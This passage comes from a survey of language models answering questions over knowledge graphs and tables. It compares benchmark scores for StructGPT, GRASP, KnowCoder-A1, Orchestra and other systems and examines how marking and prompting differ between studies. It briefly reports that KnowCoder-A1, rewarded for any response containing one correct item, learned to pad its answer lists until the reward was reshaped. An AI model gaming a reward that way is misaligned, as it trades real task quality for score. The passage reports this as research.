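With this corrected, DATER, the best untuned system on the list, was 8.4 points ahead of the best fine-tuned one on WikiTableQuestions, so StructGPT's 48.4 is weak evidence of the limits of prompting at the time. A good part of DATER's lead came from Codex, though, because Guo and colleagues report only 52.8 for DATER with GPT-3.5-turbo, the model family behind ChatGPT. Their own method reaches 76.0 with GPT-4o-mini, also without training. On TabFact, StructGPT was slightly ahead of the untrained DATER and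 3.7 points behind PASTA, the best fine-tuned model that Ye and colleagues list.

Even the TabFact comparison is approximate. Ye and colleagues used the small official test set of 2,024 statements and reported a score of 85.9 for TAPEX. Jiang and colleagues list 84.2, the score from the original TAPEX paper, so their TabFact column probably mixes results from two test sets. With 85.9 as the baseline, StructGPT's lead over TAPEX would be 1.2 points, which is within the sampling error for a test of that size.

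Some of the trained scores were not the best available either. Ye and colleagues list another fine-tuned model, OmniTab, at 61.2 on WikiTableQuestions, which would widen the gap from 9.1 points to 12.8. On WebQSP, UniKGQA's 75.1 is from the plainest of its three variants. *UniKGQA* (2022) gives 77.2 for the strongest, in which training also updates the language model that encodes the questions and relations. Four of StructGPT's six authors had built UniKGQA, so they knew of the better variant. StructGPT trails that variant by 4.6 points with the June ChatGPT and by 1.9 with the August one.

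The direct-prompting scores on Spider have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues write that they gave plain ChatGPT the same instructions as StructGPT, so that only access to the data would differ. Yet their three direct scores (70.1, 58.6 and 63.4) are identical to those published in March in *A comprehensive evaluation of ChatGPT's zero-shot Text-to-SQL capability* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Jiang and colleagues credit that study for three of the trained models' scores, and they probably took the direct ones from it too. Liu and colleagues used a prompt from OpenAI's demonstration website without trying any others. The 4.7 points that StructGPT added on Spider may therefore include the effect of a different prompt or an earlier version of ChatGPT.

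Two months after StructGPT's first version, Dong and colleagues got a higher score from ChatGPT on Spider, 81.8, with their C3 prompting pipeline. In October 2023, *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* reported that few-shot prompting had reached about 85% on Spider, against about 80% for specialised models with 3 billion parameters.

### Direct prompting without the graph

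StructGPT's largest gains are on knowledge graphs. The loop raised the score by 62.9 points on 2-hop MetaQA and 37.0 on 3-hop, but on tables and databases it never added more than 5.1 points with the June ChatGPT. This difference could suggest that ChatGPT is bad at reading graphs and that the loop fixes this.

The direct prompts differed, however. For tables, Jiang and colleagues put the whole table into the prompt, with no special handling for tables that were too long. For databases, they included the table names, column names and foreign keys. For knowledge graphs, they included only the question, so ChatGPT had to answer questions about films from memory. It scored 31.0 on 2-hop MetaQA, and the 62.9-point gain over that score is the effect of having the data. Only the results for tables and databases compare two ways of presenting the same data, and on those the loop added 3 to 5 points.

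Even as a measure of memory, the direct score depends heavily on the marking. *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?* (2023) also tested ChatGPT on WebQSP without the graph and reports 83.7, against 61.2 in StructGPT. Its marking program cuts ChatGPT's reply into phrases, adds known aliases to each gold answer, and accepts any phrase close enough in meaning to one of them, so a long reply has many chances to match. The study also used about 4,700 WebQSP questions, nearly the whole benchmark, while the usual test set has 1,639. In this study, ChatGPT without any data beat the best fine-tuned score listed, 73.1. The 22.5-point difference between the two ChatGPT scores is nine times the gap between StructGPT and UniKGQA.

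A later experiment shows how much StructGPT's own score depends on the graph. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, list StructGPT at 76.4 on WebQSP with the full graph. After the random removal of 40% of the triples that lie on the paths to the gold answers, it scored 60.1, about what ChatGPT had scored from memory in 2023. (The strongest model that El Khatib and Difallah ran without a graph, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 80.7.)

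### Where StructGPT failed

Jiang and colleagues randomly sampled StructGPT's failures on WebQSP, WikiTableQuestions and Spider, 50 per benchmark in the first version of the paper and 100 in the published one, and sorted them by hand into five categories. In a selection error, ChatGPT did not pick the relevant relation, column, row or table. In a reasoning error, it had the relevant information but still gave a wrong answer or query. The other categories were answers in an unusable format, answers that contradict the fetched data, and all remaining errors.

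StructGPT failed on 27.4% of the WebQSP questions, and 74% of those failures were selection errors. Jiang and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of picking one relation out of thousands. Correcting every selection error would have raised StructGPT's score by at most about 20 points, to about 93, because some of those questions would have failed at a later step.

MetaQA offers a rough check on this explanation. Its graph has only nine relations and 135,000 triples, according to *KnowledgeNavigator* (2023), so picking a relation is much easier there. StructGPT scored 94.2 on 1-hop MetaQA but 72.6 on WebQSP, where most questions also take a single hop (*Generate-on-Graph*, 2024). The questions also differ in style, since people typed the WebQSP ones into a search engine while the MetaQA ones follow templates. Still, the scores fit the idea that the number of relations to choose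 from causes most of the errors.

On Spider, reasoning errors made up 62% of the failures and lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. Spider databases have few tables, so ChatGPT seldom had much trouble finding the right ones, but it got the SQL wrong. However, "reasoning error" covers every case in which ChatGPT had the right tables and its query still failed the comparison with the gold query, whether or not the logic was at fault.

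Liu and colleagues report one failure by plain ChatGPT that is hard to classify. The question asks for each stadium's name and number of concerts. The gold query uses an ordinary join, which drops stadiums that had no concerts. ChatGPT tends to write a `LEFT JOIN` instead, which keeps those stadiums and gives them a count of zero. Many users would prefer that answer, but it fails under execution accuracy whenever some stadium had no concerts. A person sorting failures by hand could reasonably call this a reasoning error, although a model trained on Spider would avoid it by having learned the benchmark's conventions.

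On WikiTableQuestions, selection, reasoning and format errors were about equally common. (Jiang and colleagues call this benchmark WikiSQL when discussing the result, but their sample came from WikiTableQuestions.) Because the samples are small, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The contrast between WebQSP and Spider is larger than that, so one general remedy would not close both gaps.

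### How errors add up over several hops

StructGPT handles a multi-hop question one hop at a time, so a mistake at any hop can ruin the answer. If ChatGPT gets each hop right with probability $p$, and mistakes at different hops are independent, it gets all $n$ hops right with probability $p^n$. On 1-hop MetaQA questions StructGPT scored 94.2%, so the prediction for three hops is

$$0.942^3 = 0.836.$$

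The measured score was 80.2%, 3.4 points lower. A small error rate at each step is therefore enough to produce most of the drop from 94.2%. The other 3.4 points could come from decisions that 1-hop questions hardly test, such as whether to stop or go on.

The same arithmetic is less accurate for two-hop questions. It predicts 88.7%, but StructGPT scored 93.9%, almost the same as on one hop. The test set has 14,872 questions, so chance can't explain a five-point difference. The error may come from assuming that every mistake makes the final answer wrong. If a question asks who directed the films that an actor starred in, ChatGPT could miss half of the films and still name a correct director, and Hits@1 requires only one. Jiang and colleagues also ran the loop with Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and its two-hop score does not fit the rule either. The multiplication is still useful as a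 first estimate.

The rule also fails for the trained models that Jiang and colleagues list:

| System | 1 hop, measured | 3 hops, predicted | 3 hops, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructGPT, zero-shot | 94.2 | 83.6 | 80.2 |
| KV-Mem | 96.2 | 89.0 | 48.9 |
| GraftNet | 97.0 | 91.3 | 77.7 |
| EmbedKGQA | 97.5 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| UniKGQA | 97.5 | 92.7 | 99.1 |

UniKGQA did better on three hops than on one, which would not happen if errors multiplied with each hop. *UniKGQA* attributes the near-perfect scores on MetaQA to the benchmark's questions, which come from a few handwritten templates over nine relation types. The training set contains 114,196 3-hop questions, so a model can learn to match each template to its whole path instead of choosing each hop separately. This probably explains much of the 18.9-point gap on 3-hop MetaQA, and real questions, which follow no template, would give a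 trained model a smaller advantage. Training does not guarantee an advantage, since the older models KV-Mem and GraftNet trained on MetaQA questions and still scored lower on three hops than StructGPT did without any.

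## Question answering over knowledge graphs

StructGPT's largest gains came on knowledge graphs, mostly because its loop gave ChatGPT access to data it otherwise lacked. Comparisons on graphs therefore have to distinguish whether a model answers from memory, answers from triples that a program has fetched and put in the prompt, or writes a query, usually after searching the graph and running trial queries. This choice can change the same model's score by more than 60 points.

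### Identifiers, relation names and sets of answers

Walter and Bast use the question "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" to show what a query over Wikidata involves. Wikidata is the public knowledge graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. One correct query is:

```sparql
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person p:P39 ?term .
  ?term ps:P39 wd:Q17989863 ; pq:P580 ?start .
  OPTIONAL { ?term pq:P582 ?end . }
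  FILTER(?start <= "2011-12-31T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
  FILTER(!BOUND(?end) || ?end > "2011-12-31T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
}
```

`P39` means "position held", `Q17989863` is the office of governor of Ohio, and `P580` and `P582` are the start and end of a term. The end date is optional because a sitting governor has none. Walter and Bast expect an unaided language model to know the syntax and the common property `P39`, but to make up the identifier of the office. Wikidata has 2.2 billion distinct subjects, so a model can't realistically memorise them.

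Entity linking matches a name in the question to its identifier. StructGPT and KnowCoder-A1, an agent trained by Chen and colleagues, skip this step because they receive the correct identifiers with each question. So do *KGFR* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *iQUEST* (Wang and Yu, 2025), which keep the language model untuned. GRASP has to find the entities itself, so its task is harder than that of the systems it is usually compared with. Some entities have no name to match. In one of iQUEST's failures, a search for the school that publishes the Harvard Review led only to `m.01066g18`, a Freebase node without a label.

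Relations cause a different problem, because a graph can have thousands of them. Walter and Bast's search index holds about 21,000 relations for Freebase and 12,000 for Wikidata, but only 67 for DBLP, a computer science bibliography. The names also differ between graphs. The relation between a country and its capital is `/location/country/capital` in Freebase and `P36` in Wikidata, so a model that has learned the names in one graph can't simply reuse them in the other.

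Many questions have several correct answers, and a good query returns all of them. Cui and colleagues trained a retriever that ranks entities by how well they fit a question. If their system returns the ten top-ranked entities for every WebQSP question, at least one is correct for 88.5% of questions, but the F1 is only 29.5 because most of the ten are wrong. Chen and colleagues had the same problem in training. When they rewarded KnowCoder-A1 for any response with at least one correct item, it learned to return long lists, and its F1 on GrailQA was 62.8 instead of 80.5.

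### Answering from memory

The broadest test of how well language models answer questions from memory is now mainly of historical interest. In March 2023, *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?* tested several language models on about 190,000 questions from eight benchmarks, without giving them a graph. The table compares ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the best fine-tuned system that the study lists for each benchmark. Scores are F1 for LC-QuAD 2.0, GraphQuestions and QALD-9, and accuracy for the others.

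| Benchmark | Best fine-tuned system | ChatGPT, from memory | GPT-4, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 73.1 | 83.7 | 90.5 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 72.2 | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| GrailQA | 76.3 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| KQA Pro | 93.9 | 47.9 | 57.2 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 33.1 | 42.8 | 55.0 |
| GraphQuestions | 31.8 | 53.1 | 63.2 |
| QALD-9 | 67.8 | 45.7 | 57.2 |
| MKQA | 46.0 | 44.3 | 59.2 |

GPT-4 beat the fine-tuned system on four of the eight benchmarks. Two of those wins were over systems that scored only about 32 or 33, so they are weak evidence of how good GPT-4's memory was. On GrailQA and KQA Pro, two of the newer benchmarks, GPT-4 was 25 and 37 points behind. It got 83% of comparison questions right but only 43% of counting questions, perhaps because text rarely states the count a question asks for.

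The study's lenient marking favoured the language models. Its error rate was only 2.7% in a hand check of 3,000 questions, so the advantage probably came more from replies that mentioned several candidates than from the loose matching of names. Wang and Yu marked more strictly, with Hits@1, and got much lower scores from GPT-4o, a later model: 71.0 on WebQSP, 40.1 on ComplexWebQuestions and 33.6 on GrailQA. Their prompts and test questions differed too, so the marking may not explain the whole drop.

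A newer model did no better on a less well-known set of facts. In *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Shrestha and Kim (2025) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, on MetaQA, the benchmark about films. They asked it to list every answer it knew, up to 50 per question. Its hit rate, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in the list, was 0.56 on 1-hop questions and 0.21 on 3-hop questions. Its micro-F1 was 0.28 on 1-hop questions and 0.25 on 3-hop questions. Micro-F1 pools the answers to all questions before computing precision and recall, so questions with many answers count more.

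Only 19% of the answers GPT-5-mini listed for 1-hop questions matched the gold answers. Some of the rest may be true, since a real film that is missing from MetaQA's graph counts as a wrong answer. Listing such a film still fails the task, which is to report what the graph contains.

### Answering from retrieved triples

iQUEST shows how much the triples themselves add. It works through a question in rounds:

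1. A language model writes a simpler sub-question, such as which area a particular storm hit.
2. A program fetches the neighbours of the current entity from Freebase.
3. A small trained network scores the neighbours and keeps the three most relevant.
4. The language model answers the sub-question and either gives a final answer or starts another round.

Wang and Yu trained only the graph neural network in step 3 and left the language model unchanged. They trained the network on single-hop examples from the benchmarks' training sets to tell relevant neighbours from random ones. It computes each entity's vector partly from the vectors of its neighbours, so that the vector includes information from one hop ahead. For example, an entity for the Harry Potter films may look irrelevant to a question about a composer until the network uses its link to John Williams.

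Wang and Yu added these parts to GPT-4o one at a time. The scores are Hits@1, and the GrailQA column covers a random sample of 1,000 questions.

| GPT-4o with | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 40.1 | 71.0 | 33.6 |
| Triples from the graph | 63.3 | 84.3 | 67.4 |
| Triples and sub-questions | 68.4 | 88.1 | 69.3 |
| Triples, sub-questions and the trained network | 73.9 | 88.9 | 73.5 |

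Access to the graph raised iQUEST's scores by 13 to 34 points, and its trained network added 1 to 5. Chain-of-Question, which fine-tunes a small model to split up questions and uses GPT-3.5 to reason over the parts, scored 78.8 on ComplexWebQuestions and 78.1 on WebQSP. iQUEST scored 5 points lower on ComplexWebQuestions, which has longer questions, and 11 points higher on WebQSP, which is easier.

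Triples do not help a model that cannot use them. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 46.5 on WebQSP from memory but 30.5 with the graph. Scores with triples also partly reflect the model's memory, because iQUEST falls back on what the language model knows when the graph has no answer. Asked which child actor was in the film with the *Forrest Gump* soundtrack, iQUEST went through seven sub-questions without finding the film in the graph, and the language model then answered Haley Joel Osment from memory.

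KGFR relies more on its trained part, a graph neural network retriever with 28 million parameters. Before any questions arrive, a language model writes a plain description of every relation from its name and five example triples, which makes the retriever less dependent on one graph's naming scheme. For each question, the retriever starts from the given entity and expands hop by hop. It adds no new entities along a relation that leads to more than 100 neighbours, such as "citizens" from China, but still follows others, such as "capital". It then gives the language model 20 candidate answers with supporting triples and paths. The language model answers or requests more, for up to three rounds.

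Cui and colleagues trained the retriever on questions with gold answers, 2,848 from WebQSP or 27,639 from ComplexWebQuestions, and did not tune the language model. With GPT-4-turbo, KGFR had an F1 of 76.2 on WebQSP and 62.3 on ComplexWebQuestions, the highest in their table. But the table leaves out the strongest fine-tuned systems. Walter and Bast list RGR-KBQA at 80.7 on WebQSP and ChatKBQA at 77.8 on ComplexWebQuestions, 4.5 and 15.5 points higher than KGFR. KGFR also searched a smaller graph, which Cui and colleagues built by merging the subgraphs around the questions' entities. For WebQSP, this graph had 1.3 million entities, compared with more than 45 million in Freebase.

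Their results with a small language model come closer to isolating the effect of tuning:

| System | Language model | WebQSP, F1 | ComplexWebQuestions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGFR | Llama 2 7B, untuned | 55.7 | 44.6 |
| GNN-RAG | Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 71.3 | 59.4 |
| KGFR | GPT-4, untuned | 73.4 | 61.9 |

With the same 7-billion-parameter model, the fine-tuned system scored about 15 points higher than the untuned one on both benchmarks. The two systems use different retrievers, so not all of the difference is due to tuning. When the untuned system used GPT-4 instead, it scored higher than the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter system.

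Cui and colleagues also ran the system on 1,000 GrailQA questions, using the retriever trained on ComplexWebQuestions. It scored 79.4 on i.i.d. questions, 74.8 on compositional ones and 82.4 on zero-shot ones. GrailQA defines these categories relative to its own training set, which the retriever never used, so they lose their usual meaning here. The retriever may also have seen some of the relations in training, since both benchmarks draw on Freebase. Cui and colleagues do not say which metric they report, and their score for at least one comparison system differs from another paper's. They list Think-on-Graph, a method that prompts a language model to walk through the graph, at 68.7, while Wang and Yu list it at 81.4. The two scores probably come from different language models.

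### Writing queries and testing them

The simplest kind of query is a path. Shrestha and Kim gave GPT-5-mini the names of MetaQA's nine relations and asked it to choose which ones to follow at each hop. If a question asks for the genres of films by a given writer, the correct path is `written_by` followed by `has_genre`. A program then follows the chosen path through the graph and collects the answers.

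| MetaQA questions | GPT-5-mini, from memory | GPT-5-mini, choosing a path | Qwen3-4B, choosing a path | Qwen3-4B after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 2 hops | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 3 hops | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

GPT-5-mini recalled few of the facts but nearly always identified where to find them. Its prompt included five worked examples and, as a hint, the number of hops, so this is a few-shot result. Shrestha and Kim tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on paths that GPT-5-mini had written for 10,000 training questions per hop level. Tuning raised its micro-F1 on 3-hop questions by 50 points, to about the level that GPT-5-mini reached with prompting alone.

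A list of relations fits in a prompt when there are nine, but not when there are 21,000. GRASP deals with this by letting the language model search. Its prompt names the available graphs and gives general rules for working step by step, and it contains nothing about how any particular graph is organised. The same prompt serves Wikidata, Freebase and every other graph that Walter and Bast tried. The model can call these functions:

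| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `search_entity` | Entities whose names match some keywords |
| `search_property` | Relations whose names are close in meaning to a phrase |
| `search_property_of_entity` | The same, limited to relations that a given entity has |
| `search_object_of_property` | Entities or values that occur with a given relation |
| `list` | Up to 10 example triples |
| `execute` | The result of a trial query, or an error message |
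| `answer`, `cancel` | Nothing; they end the run with a query or an explanation |

For the governor question, the model would search for the office and for a relation like "position held", list some triples to see how Wikidata stores terms of office, run a draft query, and revise it if the result is empty or odd. In a version called GRASP-F, the same model then checks the final query against the rules without seeing the earlier steps and can send it back for revision up to twice.

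The table compares the F1 scores of GRASP-F, using GPT-4.1, and the best fine-tuned system that Walter and Bast list for each benchmark. They tested GRASP-F on 200 sampled questions per benchmark, so its scores have a margin of error of about six or seven points.

| Benchmark | Graph | GRASP-F, GPT-4.1 | Best fine-tuned system listed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions | Freebase | 58.5 | 77.8 (ChatKBQA) | 19.3 |
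| WebQSP | Freebase | 62.2 | 80.7 (RGR-KBQA) | 18.5 |
| WikiWebQuestions | Wikidata | 75.2 | 71.9 (WikiSP) | −3.3 |
| SPINACH | Wikidata | 42.6 | 7.1 (WikiSP) | −35.5 |
| QALD-10 | Wikidata | 70.6 | none | |
| QALD-7 | Wikidata | 81.5 | none | |

SPINACH consists of queries that people requested on a Wikidata forum and has no training set. WikiSP therefore had to answer questions unlike its training data, and nearly always failed. The −35.5 is a fair measure of how badly a fine-tuned model can do outside its benchmark, but not of how a model trained on such questions would score.

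Comparing WebQSP with WikiWebQuestions is more informative, because WikiWebQuestions adapts the WebQSP questions to Wikidata. On these similar questions, GRASP-F scored 13 points higher on Wikidata than on Freebase, which closed the gap with the fine-tuned systems. GPT-4.1 probably learned Wikidata's conventions much better than Freebase's in its general training. It may also have memorised some queries, a problem examined in a later section.

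With GPT-4.1 mini, adding three solved questions similar to the test question raised GRASP's WebQSP score from 46.1 to 71.0, while adding three random ones raised it only to 57.4. On WikiWebQuestions, similar examples added 8 points and random ones added nothing. A few well-chosen examples can therefore close a large part of the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned models on Freebase. WebQSP's answer key also has errors, which may lower an untuned model's score more than that of a model trained on the benchmark.

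GRASP-F did worse on less popular graphs. It scored 17.3 on OpenStreetMap and 20.7 on UniProt, a protein database, with 50 questions for each, though Walter and Bast note that these queries are also more complex. On DBLP it could not find citations, because the graph connects a paper to its citations only through a second kind of identifier. Walter and Bast found that the models also tended to skip the relation search and invent relation names, even after their trial queries failed.

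### A trained agent

KnowCoder-A1 works much like GRASP, but Chen and colleagues trained it to use its tools. It can search for entity types, fetch the one- and two-hop surroundings of a variable in a partial query, and run queries. Training took three stages: a supervised one on 1,702 worked solutions, then two of reinforcement learning. The score behind the reward in those two is

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R},$$

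where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The second stage used $\beta=0.5$, which favours precision. Suppose the gold set has two answers. A response with one of them and nothing else gets 0.83, and a response with both plus two wrong ones gets 0.56. Ordinary F1 would give both responses 0.67. This made it unprofitable to pad the list of answers. The last stage switched to F1, so that the model also had a reason to find the complete set.

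The table gives the F1 scores on GrailQA, with TIARA as the full-data supervised baseline.

| System | GrailQA training questions | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowCoder-A1, after the first stage | 563 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| KnowCoder-A1, fully trained | 3,563 | 81.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 80.5 |
| TIARA | 44,337 | 91.2 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 81.9 |

KnowCoder-A1 scored 10 points below TIARA on questions that resemble the training set (i.i.d.) and 3 points above it on questions with unfamiliar relations (zero-shot). If Chen and colleagues' 600 test questions have the same mix as the full test set, about 150 are i.i.d. and 300 are zero-shot, so the margins of error are roughly six and four points. The i.i.d. deficit is therefore real, but the zero-shot lead could be chance. The pattern makes sense because an agent that can inspect the graph depends less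 on having seen a relation before.

Chen and colleagues also tried to train the model not to invent relations, by penalizing every tool call that used a name it had not yet seen in the graph and every query that timed out. F1 on GrailQA fell from 80.5 to 73.0. They suspect that the penalties discouraged trial and error that would have led to the right answer.

KnowCoder-A1 scored higher than GRASP-F with GPT-4.1, a much larger model, on the Freebase benchmarks both teams used. It scored 77.2 against 62.2 on WebQSP and 68.3 against 58.5 on ComplexWebQuestions. The test samples differ, and KnowCoder-A1 received entities that were already linked, so the advantage from training is probably smaller than these 10 to 15 points.

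### Results from 2026

Agents with search tools have kept improving, but their newest results are hard to compare with those of fine-tuned models. In *KGVoyager*, Wisam and Li (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, and three open models on four specialist graphs with 88 to 108 questions each, but they did not include a fine-tuned system. Solved questions are scarce for such graphs, so there is often nothing to train on.

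KGVoyager needs less preparation than GRASP, which relies on an index of every entity in the graph. For DBLP, that index has 141 million entries and takes up 21 GB. KGVoyager indexes only the 35 entity types and looks for a name within the relevant type. Averaged over the four models and four graphs, KGVoyager had an F1 of 64.6, against 60.9 for GRASP.

The choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of agent. On a graph about soil carbon, KGVoyager scored 85.4 with GPT-6 Sol and 46.9 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025. On a graph of local government services, GPT-6 Sol scored 67.5.

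Systems built for one field can still have an advantage over general ones. In *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report that their system came first of eight in that year's competition, with up to 59% higher accuracy than the runner-up. It also runs as a public service for bioinformatics databases. Wisam and Li describe an earlier bioinformatics system from the same group as relying on curated pairs of questions and queries and on the schemas of particular graphs. If SPARQL-LLM still relies on these, its win is evidence for few-shot prompting with expert material rather than for zero-shot models.

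## Question answering over tables

The main difficulty with a large knowledge graph is finding the few facts that matter, but most Wikipedia tables fit whole in a prompt, so the model only has to pick out the relevant cells and then count, sort or calculate correctly. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* that a model's early layers scan the table and its middle layers concentrate on the relevant cells. Untuned models now do this task better than models trained for it a few years ago. Training still helps small models a lot, especially on WikiSQL, where StructGPT's gap was widest.

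### Small, flat tables

Most tables in WikiTableQuestions and TabFact are flat, meaning they have a single row of headers and no merged cells. The most accurate trained model that Guo and colleagues list for WikiTableQuestions is CABINET, from 2024, which scored 69.1%. Its developers designed it to reduce the noise from irrelevant cells. The best on TabFact is again PASTA, whose developers first trained it to fill in blanks in sentences about tables.

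The untuned scores in the next table come from Guo and colleagues' own system, ProgramTab; the Orchestra system described in *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026); and single-prompt tests in *Beyond Linearization* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Language model | Tuned on the task? | WikiTableQuestions | TabFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
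| CABINET | BART | Yes | 69.1 | |
| PASTA | DeBERTaV3 | Yes | | 90.8 |
| ProgramTab | GPT-4o-mini | No | 76.0 | 89.6 |
| Orchestra | DeepSeek-V3 | No | 75.8 | 93.0 |
| Single prompt | Qwen2.5-72B | No | 73.6 | 92.3 |
| Single prompt | GPT-5-mini | No | 76.4 | 94.5 |
| Single prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 78.6 | 91.2 |

All five untuned systems beat CABINET on WikiTableQuestions by 4.5 to 9.5 points, well beyond the margin of error of about 1.3 points. On TabFact, the untuned systems score between 1.2 points below PASTA and 3.7 points above it, and three of the five differences are within or close to the margin of error.

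These results don't show that tuning no longer helps, because BART and DeBERTaV3 are far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Tuning a large modern model on WikiTableQuestions might well raise its score too. The two pipelines also used some benchmark examples, so their results are few-shot. Orchestra's prompts contain five solved questions from the training set, and ProgramTab's contain worked examples for each step.

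### How Orchestra and ProgramTab work

Both systems make several model calls per question and run the calculations in a database program or Python, but they divide the work differently.

Orchestra gives the planning and the coding to separate copies of the same model. Jiang, Wei and colleagues illustrate the task with a table of ships and the question "Which ship in Auckland had the fastest speed in knots?" The table has no speed column. The speeds are in a column called "propulsion", in entries such as "76 bhp diesel, 9 knots (17 km/h)". The work would go roughly like this:

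1. The logic agent reads the table and asks for the names and propulsion entries of the ships in Auckland.
2. The query agent turns this request into SQL, runs it and returns the smaller table.
3. The logic agent sees that the speeds are inside longer strings and asks for the numbers. The query agent writes Python code to extract them.
4. The logic agent asks for the ships in order of speed, and the query agent sorts them.
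5. A decision agent reads the logic agent's reasoning, without the worked examples, and gives the final answer, Manawanui i.

The logic agent never sees any code, which keeps its prompt short. This matters more for small models than for large ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, an older agent called ReAcTable, which plans and codes in a single conversation, answered only 2.5% of WikiTableQuestions correctly because its responses were mostly incoherent. Orchestra answered 64.9% correctly with the same model.

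Orchestra then repeats the whole process five times and takes a vote. The reasoning behind the vote is that the best answer $a$ to question $Q$ about table $T$ is the most probable one when averaged over all possible lines of reasoning. Nobody can list them all, so Orchestra samples five, $r_1,\dots,r_5$, and treats their average as an estimate:

$$P(a\mid Q,T)\approx\frac{P(a\mid r_1,Q,T)+\dots+P(a\mid r_5,Q,T)}{5}$$

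In practice, Orchestra picks the answer that comes up most often. On TableBench, a harder table benchmark, it made about 24 model calls and read 180,000 tokens per question, compared with one call and 818 tokens for a plain prompt.

ProgramTab needs only four model calls. Guo and colleagues built it around a common problem with web tables, which is that their columns are too messy for SQL. In one table, a "year" column contains "1931", "spring 1932" and "1933/34". In another, a football team's results look like "w 27-20", so a query can't count wins without first separating the letter from the score. ProgramTab works in five steps:

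1. A small search model ranks the rows by similarity to the question, and the ten best serve as a sample of the table.
2. The language model picks the relevant columns.
3. It writes Python code that cleans those columns, for example by extracting the year or adding a column for wins.
4. It splits the question into smaller ones and writes SQL for each, ending with a query for the whole question.
5. It reads the query's result and answers.

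The cleaning and the SQL run on all the rows, so the ten-row sample doesn't limit the answer. In Guo and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, removing the cleaning step lowered accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 70.3% to 59.4%, and removing the smaller questions lowered it to 65.0%. On TabFact, whose statements are simpler, the losses were 4.3 and 1.8 percentage points.

### How much the pipelines add

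Jiang, Wei and colleagues report large gains from Orchestra. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 63.5% with a plain step-by-step prompt to 75.8% on WikiTableQuestions, and from 87.4% to 93.0% on TabFact. But the size of the gain depends on how good the plain prompt was, and Wang, Gan and colleagues got much better results from plain prompts with some of the same models:

| Pipeline, model and benchmark | Pipeline | Plain prompt, Jiang, Wei and colleagues | Plain prompt, Wang, Gan and colleagues |
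|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra, Qwen2.5-72B, WikiTableQuestions | 75.4 | 60.5 | 73.6 |
| Orchestra, Qwen2.5-72B, TabFact | 91.1 | 82.3 | 92.3 |
| ProgramTab, GPT-4o-mini, WikiTableQuestions | 76.0 | | 72.4 |
| ProgramTab, GPT-4o-mini, TabFact | 89.6 | | 90.5 |

With the better plain prompt as the baseline, Orchestra's gain on WikiTableQuestions falls from 14.9 points to 1.8, and both pipelines score slightly below the plain prompt on TabFact. Both groups asked the model to reason step by step, so the difference between their plain-prompt scores must come from other details. One possible cause is that Jiang, Wei and colleagues used a setting that makes the model vary its answers, which helps Orchestra's vote but probably hurts a single attempt. Wang, Gan and colleagues had the model always choose its most likely next word. The wording of the prompt may also matter, because exact matching marks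 a correct answer wrong if it is in the wrong format.

The way the model answered affected scores more than either pipeline did. In tests by Wang, Gan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B scored 56.6% on WikiTableQuestions when it answered immediately, 61.7% when given a few solved examples, and 73.6% when it wrote out its reasoning. ChatGPT's low score in StructGPT's direct test (43.3%) may therefore be partly due to the lack of written reasoning.

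Pipelines can still help when the baseline is strong. Wang, Gan and colleagues' own method, TabGR, rewrites the table as triples of row, column name and cell value, and moves the triples most relevant to the question to the front of the prompt. It raised Qwen2.5-72B from 73.6% to 79.2% on WikiTableQuestions. GPT-5-mini gained 9.0 points, to 85.4%, the highest score in their tests. Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 2.3 points, to 80.9%.

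Neither model was the strongest available by late 2026, so single-prompt scores have probably risen further. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 failed on some easy questions. Asked which of two cars gets better mileage, it chose the Fiat 500, at 46 miles per gallon, over the Mini Cooper, at 52. Asked how many songs in a discography were released only as singles, it answered 22, but the gold answer is 18. It also lost track of its position in a table whose "year" and "name" columns appear twice side by side.

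Most of the success is on small tables. About 83% of the test questions in WikiTableQuestions come with tables of under 1,000 tokens. With Llama 3.3 70B, TabGR scored 82.1% on those questions but 65.4% on questions with tables of more than 4,000 tokens. Only 81 questions had tables that long, but TabGR scored about the same, 65.5%, on a separate benchmark of 1,110 questions about long tables.

### Tuning small models on harder tables

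Tables in business reports and official statistics often have merged cells and several levels of headers. *TableEval* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,325 questions in Chinese about 617 tables in Chinese and English. The researchers took the tables from financial, government, academic and industry documents published in 2024, partly to avoid tables that the models might have seen in training. A language model grades the answers against reference answers, and the score is F1.

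They also tuned three small models on 16,844 other question-answer pairs:

| Model | All tasks | Looking up information | Numerical analysis | Multi-step reasoning | Table structure |
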